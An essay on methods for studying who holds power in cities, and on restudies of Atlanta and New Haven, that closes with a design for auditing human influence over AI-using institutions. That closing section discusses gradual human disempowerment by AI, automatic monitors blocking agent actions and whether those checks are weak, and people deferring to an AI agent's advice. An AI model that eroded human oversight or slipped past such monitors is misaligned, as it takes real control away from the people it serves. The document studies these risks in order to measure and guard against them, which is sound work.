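- The European Committee of the Regions (2024), an EU body of local and regional politicians, describes a 2021 survey with 3,276 interviews from more than 20,000 invitations. That is a response rate of about 16 per cent at most. Weighting the answers by country corrects the balance between countries, but not the difference between politicians who reply and those who do not.
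- Eurocities (2025), a network of large cities, had answers from 86 mayors in 26 countries, or about three per country, and warned that its country results were only indicative. For the 2026 edition, Eurocities had 88 responses from its 221 member cities. The share naming climate action as their single top priority fell from 15 to 8 per cent, a difference of only about six mayors.

Researchers can also measure the law directly. For the Local Autonomy Index, Andreas Ladner and colleagues had experts score features such as whether municipalities can set their own taxes and how closely higher governments supervise them. The second edition covers 57 countries from 1990 to 2020. The index can help researchers compare mayors whose municipalities have similar powers, but it does not show who has influence within a municipality. A London School of Economics database covers city governments and mayors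 in 162 cities in 37 countries, and could help researchers choose places to study.

### What large surveys gave up

A survey of 30,000 councillors can give precise estimates of how councillors in different countries see their work. Its estimates of the effects of national laws are much less precise, because everyone in a country usually has the same law. With 28 countries, a simple correlation between a national law and councillors' average influence must reach about 0.37 to be statistically significant, however many councillors answer. Surveying councillors before and after their country changes the law would be more informative, especially if similar countries kept theirs.

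The main disadvantage of using the same questionnaire in several countries is that researchers don't observe decisions directly. Councillors in the earlier European surveys widely reported that they had too little influence over what their municipalities did. They may have been right, but two councillors with the same record may answer differently if one of them expects to control everything. A questionnaire sent to office-holders also leaves out people who hold no office, such as a developer who persuaded the mayor before the council met.

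Researchers could recover some of this evidence by tracing decisions in a few of the surveyed cities. A single-issue study like the neighbourhood study in East Side would take about 18 working weeks. Doing one in each of two cities in 28 countries would take about 1,000 weeks, or more than 20 years of one person's work. Covering two cities in each of six countries would take 216 weeks. A large research network could manage that, and it would show whether councillors who report more influence actually win more often. Studying two cities per country would also give a rough idea of how much the answer varies within a country.

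## Returning to the same city years later

Researchers who compare cities in different countries have to allow for different laws, customs and offices. Returning to the same city avoids much of this problem. If one study finds that bank presidents lead on most issues, a second study is needed to show whether they still lead twenty years later, under a new mayor.

A return visit can also test a forecast. Dahl expected African Americans in New Haven to gain power along roughly the path that Irish and Italian Americans had taken. A writer who reread Dahl's book after three decades pointed out in The American Prospect's *Model City* that the city had still elected only one Black mayor.

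Two studies of a city can differ because the people have changed, as when a bank president dies and a successor takes over the role. The power structure may also have changed, so that banks matter less and universities more. Or the city may be much the same, and the second researcher may have used a different method.

### Keeping people, structure and method apart

The safest way to start a restudy is to repeat the old instrument, faults included, before adding anything new. If a researcher repeats a 1950 panel of judges in 1975 and also traces decisions, the two panels are comparable, and a later researcher can compare new decisions with those traced in 1975. Schulze could follow Ypsilanti's business leaders across four periods because he looked for the same kinds of people in each.

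When a restudy needs new categories, the researcher should apply them to the old data too. Domhoff reports that in Atlanta, Hunter interviewed 34 leaders from the Black community separately from the city's top leaders. If a later researcher put Black and white leaders on one list, Black leaders would seem to have entered the city's leadership even if nothing else had changed. Combining Hunter's two groups before comparing the studies would show how much had actually changed.

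Researchers should also report turnover of persons separately from turnover of posts. In both of these invented cities, ten of the original 40 names recur after 25 years:

| | Northport | Southport |
|---|---|---|
| Names on both lists | 10 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Posts on both lists | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

Northport has new leaders in the same banks, stores and public offices, while in Southport influence has moved to other organisations. Northport resembles the midwestern community that Lewis revisited after twelve years, where the people had changed but most of the structure had survived.

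The sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, about Muncie, Indiana, in 1929, and *Middletown in Transition* in 1937 after going back. The second book has a chapter on the power of one family of manufacturers, whom the first book hardly mentions. The Depression had weakened other local businesses, so the family's power may well have grown, but the Lynds were also paying more attention to it. Dahl cited both books in *Who Governs?* as examples of the view that a social and economic elite runs a city. A team under Theodore Caplow returned to Muncie in the late 1970s and repeated many of the Lynds' survey questions. This gave good comparisons of family life and religion, but not of power, because the Lynds had not asked in their surveys who ran the town.

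### How many names should recur

If only ten of 40 leaders are still on the list after 25 years, it may look as if three-quarters of them lost their power. But many would have gone anyway. Most of the influentials in Erickson's six border-region cities were over 50. Here is what deaths, retirements and moves might do to a group like that, using invented figures:

| Age at the first study | Leaders | Age 25 years later | Still active in the city |
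|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 8 | Under 70 | 6 |
| 45–54 | 14 | 70–79 | 2 |
| 55 and over | 18 | 80 and over | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **8** |

Ten of the 40 names recurred, and ordinary departures would have left about eight. This suggests that nearly everyone who could still lead did so, not that there was an upheaval.

An imperfect measure lowers the expected number further:

expected recurring names = names on the old list × share still active × share that an immediate repeat would find again

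If a fifth of the leaders are still active and a second panel in the same month would pick 60 per cent of the same names, the expected number is 40 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about five. Ten would then be twice as many as expected. (The calculation assumes that the leaders who stayed were no more prominent than those who left.)

Two studies give rough departure rates. In El Paso, 16 of 70 influentials withdrew from public life in about four years, or roughly 6 per cent a year. At that rate, about eight of 40 would remain after 25 years. In New Haven, Domhoff found that 14 of Dahl's economic notables had died or given up their directorships between 1958 and 1959. They made up about 9 per cent of the people he would otherwise have found both on Dahl's list and in his own business network. At 9 per cent a year, about four of 40 would remain after 25 years.

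A single year is a weak basis for a 25-year estimate, and the reasons people left also matter. Erickson put the word "retired" in quotation marks for a county judge who had lost an election. Losing an election is a loss of power, so a researcher should not count it as ordinary turnover. It is better to trace all 40 people through obituaries and directories and record when and why each one left.

### El Paso after four years

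Repeating a study after a short interval is a better test of reliability because the city has had less time to change. In the El Paso study of 1954–55, researchers asked separately who was influential in politics and in business. They found 30 political and 51 business influentials, with 11 people on both lists. In 1958 researchers asked about general influence, and 48 people received votes, of whom only eight were new.

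Erickson compared the scores of 34 people across the two studies. General influence in 1958 correlated at 0.58 with the earlier business score. Its correlation with the earlier political score was 0.30, which is too low to be statistically significant for a group this size. Together the two earlier scores accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in general influence in 1958, or about 43 per cent after adjusting for the small sample.

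Splitting each set of scores into high and low gives this result:

| | High in 1958 | Low in 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| High in 1954–55 | 7 | 5 |
| Low in 1954–55 | 4 | 18 |

Seven of the earlier high scorers were in the top group again, which is clearly better than the about four expected by chance but far from perfect.

The change of question probably lowered the correlations. But the 1958 list started from the old one, which made it easier for old names to stay on and harder for new ones to appear.

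Erickson also left out 29 people who were nominated only in the first study, arguing that too many zero scores would distort the correlation. But these people are the clearest cases of disagreement between the two lists. Most had been marginal to begin with, since only two had received more than seven nominations. His group counts do not fully add up, so it is hard to redo the calculation with these people included. The El Paso results therefore support the modest claim that prominent people tended to stay prominent more strongly than they support D'Antonio and Erickson's judgement that the method is highly reliable.

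### Atlanta after Hunter

M. Kent Jennings, a political scientist, studied Atlanta several years after Hunter did and published *Community Influentials* in 1964. He combined three methods: listing people who held economic positions, asking who had influence, and looking at who took part in particular issues. According to Domhoff, who strongly favours Hunter's side, Jennings's main study found 57 of the 59 names from his pilot study, including 23 of Hunter's top 27.

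If eight years separated the two studies and leaders left at El Paso's rate, only about 16 of Hunter's 27 leaders would have remained, but 23 appeared on Jennings's list. Part of the difference comes from Jennings's list being longer, which gave each leader a better chance of appearing. Even so, the overlap is good evidence that reputations in Atlanta were stable and that the method could find them in both studies.

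Yet Rice describes Jennings as finding pluralism where Hunter had found elitism. The people had hardly changed, so the contrast must come mainly from what the two men measured and how they interpreted it. Jennings found that most of the reputed influentials influenced at least one issue area, and that those with the strongest reputations appeared to have more influence. Hunter had no comparable figures for separate issues in 1950, so nobody can conclude that power in Atlanta became more dispersed between the two studies.

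The definition of a business leader caused similar confusion. Jennings reported that most of the influentials were not "economic dominants", a group that included local manufacturers and the managers of outside-owned branch plants. But 60 per cent of the influentials worked in commerce, finance or manufacturing. Domhoff wanted to check how many belonged to downtown firms, but Jennings would not send him the names.

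Hunter (1980) compared Atlanta's earlier leaders with a newer group and looked at the roles of Black leaders and white property developers. In both 1950 and 1970, he asked about the most important issues or projects facing the city. In 1950, 23 of 26 top leaders named a downtown business association's plan for growth. In 1970, the top leaders wanted a rapid transit system, a new airport and a downtown sports and convention centre. Black leaders had different priorities both times, naming schools and housing in 1950 and housing and jobs in 1970.

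The same investigator asked the same question, so this is fairly strong evidence that the gap in priorities lasted. It depends somewhat on the coding, though, because "growth" is broad enough to cover both a highway and a convention centre, and a transit system can also help people without cars get to work.

Access to the leadership did change. According to Atlanta Studies' *The Atlanta Way* (2021), Hunter's early work showed that white politicians who needed Black votes bargained with Black leaders informally but kept them out of formal planning. Domhoff reports that by the early 1970s, a forum with both Black and white members had replaced the private discussion groups Hunter found in 1950. Hunter's method is unlikely to explain this change, since he described the arrangements on both visits.

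The political scientist Clarence Stone covered the years between by following decisions on urban renewal from 1950 to 1970. Downtown business achieved nearly all its main aims in the first phase of the programme, from 1954 to 1962, and later got land for a stadium and a civic centre. But for a few months in 1966, power seemed to be shifting. A neighbourhood group saved half its area from clearance. After disorder in two Black neighbourhoods, the mayor set a goal of 17,000 new homes for people on low and moderate incomes, but the city got only a few thousand.

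A researcher who compared 1950 with December 1966 would probably have reported a major gain for poor neighbourhoods, but might have missed the episode altogether by comparing 1950 with 1970. Stone's continuous history shows that protest won promises, most of which lapsed once the protest died down.

Stone's *Regime Politics* (1989) continued the story into the 1980s, after Black politicians had won the mayor's office and a strong position on the council. Domhoff reads the book as evidence that their election had little or no effect on the downtown business coalition. In *Now and Then*, Stone (2015) gives a more balanced picture. White business leaders and Black political leaders had governed together since the middle of the century, and their coalition lasted even as Atlanta became majority-Black. The arrangement benefited the Black middle class, but steep inequality persisted. A count of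 office-holders would therefore show a much larger change than a history of land-use decisions.

Stone dates a change in the power structure itself to about 1980. Rich's department store once drove development in the lower part of the business district, but by 2015 Georgia State University was the main force in the area around Five Points. Across several cities, he also found that organised business had a smaller role than before and that foundations, universities and hospitals had larger ones, so the positions that carried power had changed as well as the people holding them. But he drew on selected examples and did not repeat a fixed measure, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Domhoff cites a 2003 study in which Atlanta's business coalition still led the creation of a regional transport authority in the 1990s. Listing the sponsors of the ten largest projects in each decade would be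 a fairer test than either set of examples.

### Reopening the New Haven files

Domhoff's *Who Really Rules?* (1978) re-examines power in New Haven during the 1940s and 1950s, the period Dahl had studied. Because both accounts cover the same period, changes in the city cannot explain their differences, which must come from evidence, definitions or interpretation. Domhoff interviewed participants and read the records of the Chamber of Commerce, the planning commission and the Redevelopment Agency. Dahl also gave him access to the transcripts of the original interviews. In the 1990s the papers of Mayor Lee and Edward Logue, who ran the renewal programme, became available.

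Domhoff considers the Chamber's minutes strong evidence against Dahl's conclusion that Lee had to coax business leaders into supporting renewal. On 9 November 1953, days after Lee's election, Chamber leaders discussed how to pressure the state highway commissioner. The next day they decided to ask Lee for a meeting and urge him to act. He agreed with their programme over lunch on 19 November. Yale University and the Redevelopment Agency had begun talking in October 1951, two years before he won.

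The Chamber's officers had no reason to write their minutes to impress a future researcher. But people who strongly support a programme do not necessarily make it happen, and Domhoff accepts that the minutes do not prove that the Chamber did.

Domhoff also found evidence in Dahl's own interviews. A lawyer at the Redevelopment Agency had told one of Dahl's assistants that anything done in town needed the support of the First New Haven National Bank. Logue recalled a meeting at which bank officials said they would support the rebuilding of Church Street only if the city did it "right". In *Who Governs?*, Dahl had credited Logue with the project's bold boundaries. These passages weaken Dahl's account, but they were selected by Domhoff, who is a critic of it. Two independent readers could code every transcript for who proposed, changed or blocked each project, and check whether the bank appears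 as often as Domhoff's quotations suggest.

The same bank is at the centre of Domhoff's map of business ties, with 52 connections to 28 organisations. But the bank had 25 directors, so part of that total reflects the size of its board.

The two men also explained New Haven's unusually large federal grants differently. Dahl emphasised the skill of Lee and his staff. Domhoff gave most of the credit to Yale and to Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee and US senator on the committee that oversaw urban renewal. He calculated the federal money committed per resident up to 1972:

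| Place | Renewal money per resident |
|---|---|
| New Haven | $1,018 |
| Connecticut | $175 |
| Connecticut without New Haven | $132 |
| Massachusetts | $110 |
| New York State | $70 |

Connecticut did well even with New Haven excluded, which supports the idea that someone was helping the whole state. But New Haven received nearly eight times as much per resident as the rest of Connecticut. Bush may have given special help to Yale's home city, or Lee's staff may have been much better at getting grants. The state figures cannot separate these explanations.

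Dahl replied in 1979 and, according to Domhoff's hostile account, complained that Domhoff's definition of the upper class excluded Jews and Italian Americans. Domhoff answered that the city's social clubs had excluded them and that he had only recorded the fact. Club membership is a reasonable measure of who belonged to high society, but the clubs' exclusion of some business people is evidence that business leaders did not form one social group.

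Douglas Rae's history of New Haven, *City* (2003), is the main later defence of Dahl. Domhoff says that Rae deplored the outcome of renewal, in which Yale and business gained land and poor residents lost their homes, but still thought Dahl was right about how the programme unfolded. Rae described Lee's team as "the smartest and most arrogant people" ever to run so modest a city, which fits Dahl's emphasis on city hall. *The Rebirth of Urbanism* (2005), a Shelterforce review by someone who had taken part in the city's programmes as a young man, quotes this description.

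Dahl's best argument is about timing. Planners had proposed much of the programme in the 1940s, but little happened until Lee took office. Dahl blamed the delay on cost, reluctant officials and the lack of a political process for reaching agreement. Domhoff blamed federal rules that Congress revised in 1954, a pending state court case and an undecided highway route. If Domhoff is right, other Connecticut cities with plans ready should also have made progress soon after these obstacles disappeared, whoever their mayors were. Both agree that Lee and Logue did much of the coordinating.

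Domhoff criticised Dahl for relying on what people remembered in 1957 and 1958 about events several years earlier. The same criticism applies even more strongly to Domhoff's own interviews, from the 1970s and later. His written records are stronger evidence, but they favour organised groups such as a Chamber of Commerce, which has staff to keep files. Shopkeepers who first learned from the newspaper that they would lose their premises may have left no minutes.

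Domhoff reports that in early 2012, neighbourhood candidates backed by the union UNITE HERE became the dominant force on New Haven's 30-member Board of Aldermen. Yale then agreed to provide most of the money for a programme that trains residents for local jobs. A researcher returning now should study Dahl's three issue areas again before adding hiring at Yale as a fourth.

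## Designing an audit of human influence over institutions that use AI

Hunter and Dahl disagreed about which people ran a city, but both assumed that people did. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People now influence these systems by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do most of the work, so institutions depend on their cooperation. If AI replaces human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that gain from the change can use their money to shape laws and public opinion, so a loss of human influence in one area can spread to others.

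*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An audit doesn't need that assumption, because it measures how much influence people have now and, if repeated, whether that influence is changing.

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that people create. For the state, they suggest AI's role in legal processes and policy-making, how well democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes, and the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. Legislative complexity could easily fail as a measure the way Hawley's ratio did, because many laws were hard to understand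 long before AI.

An open question is how to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework to define it, and suggests that longitudinal studies might eventually detect it early.

The methods of community power research could fill part of this gap, but their usefulness for institutions that use AI is inferred from studies of cities. The main reason to try them is that formal office does not always match actual influence in either setting. An audit also differs from a city study because one company's model may be used in hundreds of institutions, so fifty institutions with the same supplier are not fifty independent cases. What looks like a system's influence may belong to the manager who configured it or the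 company that trained it, so auditors need to record them too. Testing influence is easier in one respect than in a city, because auditors can rerun software with different settings but researchers could not do the same with people.

### Choosing institutions and decisions

Auditors should draw a random sample from a full list of one or two kinds of institution, such as benefits offices and hospitals. The sample should include some institutions that use little AI, for comparison. Volunteers would be a poor substitute, because institutions with something to hide are unlikely to come forward. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes this problem in AI research, where evidence about automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

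Each institution then needs two samples of decisions, one of routine cases and one of major choices such as budgets, eligibility rules and the purchase of the AI system. Suppose a benefits office settles 100,000 claims a year and makes ten policy decisions. If AI settles 95 per cent of the claims and people make all ten policy decisions, AI makes about 95 per cent of all decisions, although people wrote the rules. If AI also drafts the rules and nobody changes them, the overall percentage barely changes.

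Neither sample includes matters that never reached a decision. Auditors should therefore add abandoned proposals, unanswered complaints and applications that software rejected before any official saw them. The audit will still miss people who did not apply because they expected to fail.

### Recording formal authority

Auditors next use the positional method. For each kind of decision, they record who may approve it, veto it or hear an appeal, and who may change the AI system or switch it off.

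Formal control can be complicated even in one company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how control is divided at the company, which makes the Claude AI models. A trust of financially disinterested trustees can generally elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Most of the formal power therefore rests with two small groups of people, regardless of whether people or AI write the software.

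A roster like this does not show whether anyone uses the authority. A human signature on every decision, for example, shows that the signer holds an office, but not that they influenced the decision. An official who signs 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which may be enough to notice a missing page but not to reconsider the case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which humans keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

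### Asking people inside and outside

A panel of eight informants per institution could include five insiders: a senior manager, two front-line officials, the person who maintains the AI system and a union representative. The three outsiders might be an adviser at a local charity, a lawyer who handles appeals and a reporter. Outsiders matter because insiders may share a flattering view of how carefully the office checks its software.

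As in a city panel, the questions should be about particular events, such as whether anyone changed the system's proposal in a given case. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. An earlier study by Anthropic (2025) used a better mixture of evidence, combining a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 long interviews and records of how staff used the company's coding tool.

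Informants will still miss influence that comes early in the process. If software ranks 300 job applicants and a manager interviews the top five, everyone in the office may sincerely report that the manager chose whom to hire.

### Tracing what happened to each decision

For each sampled decision, auditors use logs, drafts and interviews to establish:

- who raised the matter and who proposed the first version
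- who changed it, and what the change was
- who could have overruled it, and whether anyone did

Recording these stages separately makes a large difference, because a single count of decisions would mix them together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made most of the execution decisions (how to do it).

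Auditors should say an official "could have overruled" a decision only if the official had legal authority, enough information to see that something was wrong, time to act and a workable alternative. An official who may reject a recommendation but would then have to do a week's calculations by hand has no workable alternative. Auditors can also ask which services would stop if the staff refused to work for a week. This roughly measures the influence people have because an institution needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove that influence.

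Officials vary widely in how often they overrule algorithms. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Kentucky judges, by contrast, often departed from what a risk score implied when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that a 2011 law requiring judges to consider the score changed their bail decisions at first, but that they gradually returned towards their earlier practices. The judges had kept their influence, partly at the expense of the legislators who passed the law.

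When staff rarely depart from a system's advice, it is hard to interpret this without knowing how often the advice was wrong. If the Polish system put 10 per cent of people in the wrong profile, staff who changed 1 per cent of the results corrected at most a tenth of the errors. If it was wrong in only 0.5 per cent of cases, they could have corrected every error.

An experiment can help separate deference from agreement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent. Where more than one choice was reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86 per cent of the time.

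Random assignment makes it possible to use Dahl's formula for power, which is almost impossible to apply in a city. Suppose that each choice had two options and that the 86 per cent held for both. Analysts would then choose option A with probability 0.86 when the agent favoured it and 0.14 when the agent favoured B, so

M = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

The analysts formally made every choice, but the agent's preference strongly affected what they chose. The result may not apply to officials who decide whether a family gets housing. Deferring does little harm when both options are reasonable, and people might resist clearly bad advice.

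Auditors can test officials on closed cases with the names removed, giving each official a mixture of sound and deliberately altered AI recommendations. They should not alter advice on live cases, because doing so would harm real people. Another group of officials could decide the same cases without AI. This comparison matters because, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests, human-AI teams might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output expressed systematically different values. Officials who know about any such test may read more carefully than usual, which would weaken its results.

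### Comparing outcomes with what people wanted

An institution could leave every decision to human staff and still ignore the people it serves. The last step is therefore to ask claimants, patients or residents what they wanted and compare their answers with what happened, as Schumaker did in Lawrence. Asking before the decision is best, because people may adjust their wishes to fit what they got.

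As with the notables in Lawrence, agreement between wishes and outcomes does not prove influence. The most informative decisions are those in which people's wishes conflict with the AI's recommendation. Suppose people want the recommended outcome in 80 of 100 cases and get it every time, but get their way in only two of the other 20. Their overall success rate is 82 per cent, but it is 10 per cent in the cases of conflict, which are the ones that matter for the audit.

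Even this comparison can't detect whether the AI system has shaped what people want. If people learned what to want from the same system that drafts the decisions, their wishes would seldom conflict with its recommendations. Auditors could partly check for this by asking some people who don't use the system.

### Anthropic's figures and METR's assessment

Anthropic is a useful test case because it has published several measures of AI's part in its work and has let outsiders examine others.

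| Measure | Result | What it covers | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions, September 2026 | Over 90% by Claude | Writing code | The company, from its own count |
| Research and development work, August 2026 | 26% led by Claude | Leading tasks | Claude models |
| Pace of improvement since October 2025 | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Model performance on well-specified tasks | METR, using company data |
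| Control of the board | A trust and the founders' company | Formal authority | Lawyers, in a public filing |

These figures do not conflict, because they measure different things. A team could let Claude write all its code and still choose every project itself, or it could write all the code itself but follow an agent's advice on what to build.

金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site, reports from Anthropic's filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. It also reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand each day as they contributed in total in 2024, their handwritten code would now be at most 1/45 of the total, or about 2 per cent. A very high share for Claude therefore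 does not show that people write less code than before. Counting code also gives a line of a trivial script the same weight as a line of a training algorithm. Redwood Research estimated in a post that AI could write 90 per cent of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive, because it makes low-value code so easy to produce.

The 26 per cent figure comes closer to measuring influence but depends much more on judgement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude examined how staff did the work and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model then rated the level of automation. Work counts as "led" by AI when AI does most of a task from a high-level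 instruction while people supervise, so people may still decide which tasks are worth doing.

A Claude model might rate Claude's contribution too generously, or too modestly, and two Claude models could easily share an error. Suppose that the rater missed 10 per cent of the work that Claude really led and wrongly added 10 per cent of the rest. If the true share is p, then

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.26

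and p is 20 per cent. If the rater instead missed 30 per cent of the work Claude led and added nothing, the true share would be 37 per cent.

The figure for February was under 1 per cent. If the same rater applied the same rule to both months, it can't have wrongly added as much as 10 per cent of the work in February, so a large constant bias in that direction is unlikely. The bias could still have grown as more tasks moved close to the line between sharing work and leading it, and by August over 90 per cent of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above.

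Human raters could settle much of this. If two people from outside the company each rated the same 300 randomly chosen tasks, at 15 minutes per task, the work would take 150 hours in total, or about four weeks of full-time work for one person. It would measure the share to within about 5 percentage points. The raters would need the original records, not just Claude's summaries.

According to the same report, an automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, went to human reviewers. As with the Polish job centres, these rates could reflect well-behaved systems or weak checks. Planting known violations among the records would help show which.

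In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

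METR's assessment reduces the risk of a company judging its own work, but it measures speed rather than human control. Staff could keep full control of a company's direction while its pace doubled, or lose control without the company getting any faster. The assessment also had limits that an audit would probably share. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR could disclose this removal, so readers at least know how much of the case they cannot check.

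A report's wording also affects how much readers learn from it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but a reader would learn much more from the number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

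### A budget for fifty institutions

The numbers in this budget are invented, except for two working rates from the city studies: a quarter of a day per questionnaire and a five-day week. The design combines a cheap panel in fifty institutions with full decision tracing in five.

| Task | Calculation | Working weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the sample, write and test the questionnaire | | 10 |
| Record formal authority in 50 institutions | 1 day each | 10 |
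| Question panels in 50 institutions | 8 informants × ¼ day each | 20 |
| Trace decisions in five institutions | 25 decisions × 3 days each | 75 |
| Test officials' responses to altered advice in the five | 4 weeks each | 20 |
| Survey the people affected in the five | 5 weeks each | 25 |
| Arrange access and have a second person code the records in the five | 4 weeks each | 20 |
| Reserve for tracing decisions in two more institutions | 15 weeks each | 30 |
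| **Total** | | **210** |

The audit would cost $630,000 at an invented rate of $3,000 a week. Fully studying one institution takes 28 working weeks, compared with 0.6 for a panel and a record of formal authority. METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough check on the 28-week figure, although it addressed a different question. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, or about 27 working weeks. Fully studying all fifty institutions would take 1,400 weeks.

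The work should not be spread over several years, as Dahl's was. Anthropic's figure for the share of work led by Claude rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, so a panel held in January and a decision traced in September might describe quite different institutions. Twenty people could finish the audit in about eleven weeks if the institutions granted access quickly.

Twenty-five decisions give only a rough figure for each institution. If people changed the AI's proposal in five of them, or 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 41 per cent. The five institutions are also too few to estimate how closely the panel and the records correlate, so they are mainly useful for checking whether the panel is badly wrong.

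Auditors should draw the five at random after the panel results are in, rather than choose them for convenience. They could take two from the ten institutions where informants reported the most human influence, two from the ten where informants reported the least, and one from the remaining thirty. If the panel results contained no information, both high institutions would outrank both low ones in the traced decisions one time in six. Using the reserve to add one high and one low institution would cut that chance to one in 20.

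### When the panel and the records disagree

The overlaps between lists of city leaders produced by different methods give little reason to expect the methods in an audit to agree closely, so the auditors should publish a rule for handling disagreements before they collect any data.

To make the two methods comparable, the panel in every institution answers questions about ten recent decisions, and the auditors trace the same ten, plus 15 others, in the five institutions. For each decision, both methods record whether a person set its terms or changed its result. The gap is the number of decisions that the panel credits to people minus the number that the records do. The rule could then be:

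1. **Check for simple mistakes.** A second person, who has not seen the panel's answers, codes the records again.
2. **If no gap exceeds two decisions in ten, use the panel as a rough guide to the other 45 institutions.** Publish the gaps beside the results.
3. **If the panel errs in the same direction in all five, and by more than two decisions in most of them, treat it as biased.** If errors in either direction were equally likely, all five would match no more than one time in 16. Spend the reserve, and adjust the other 45 results only if the two extra institutions show a similar gap.
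4. **If the gaps are large but go in different directions, do not rank the other 45.** Spend the reserve and look for a cause, such as a panel that works in hospitals but not in benefits offices.

The fourth case needs some care because ordinary random error would produce gaps in opposite directions at the two ends. Institutions with the highest panel scores will tend to include those the panel overrated, and those with the lowest scores will tend to include those it underrated.

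The auditors should not average the two methods' results, because each method is better for some claims. A dated draft should outweigh eight people's memories of who changed a document. But the panel may be the only evidence of whether staff stopped making proposals because the software always rejected them, and an empty file does not refute what the panel says. If only one method can provide the evidence for a claim, the auditors should report the claim as unconfirmed.

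### A profile or a single score

Suppose that the audit produces these invented results, on scales from 0 to 100:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that need a person's approval | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations that officials corrected | 10 | 60 |
| Conflicts with the AI's advice in which affected people got their way | 70 | 60 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

The offices have the same average but need different remedies. Office A should give its officials more time and information, or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard. Office B could start by asking why 40 per cent of its decisions need nobody's approval. A profile keeps this information and lets readers who care most about one part of it draw their own conclusions. It should also show how each result varies between groups, since an office can serve most people well while ignoring a minority.

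There is a reasonable case for a single index. A legislature that wants to require action when a score falls below some level needs a rule it can apply, and journalists will probably make up their own ranking if the auditors do not supply one. If auditors publish a profile of separate scores instead, every institution can advertise its best one. If the components measure the same thing with unrelated errors, combining them is also more reliable than using any one of them.

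*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human agency on such a scale, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong influence. It acknowledges that the number does not show how influence is distributed among people or which decisions they can still contest. The components above also do not meet the condition for combining them, because a signature and a corrected error are different things.

If the audit scored each office by its lowest result instead of its average, many signatures could no longer make up for uncorrected errors. Office A would score 10 and Office B 60. But the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low, and adding indicators lowers it further even if nothing has changed.

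The best compromise is to publish the profile as the main result and use the lowest score only to decide which institutions need a closer look. Nobody yet knows at what level a loss of influence becomes hard to reverse, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open question. A fixed pass mark would therefore imply knowledge that nobody has. It would also lead to disputes over scores just below the mark, such as 1.97 when the mark is 2.
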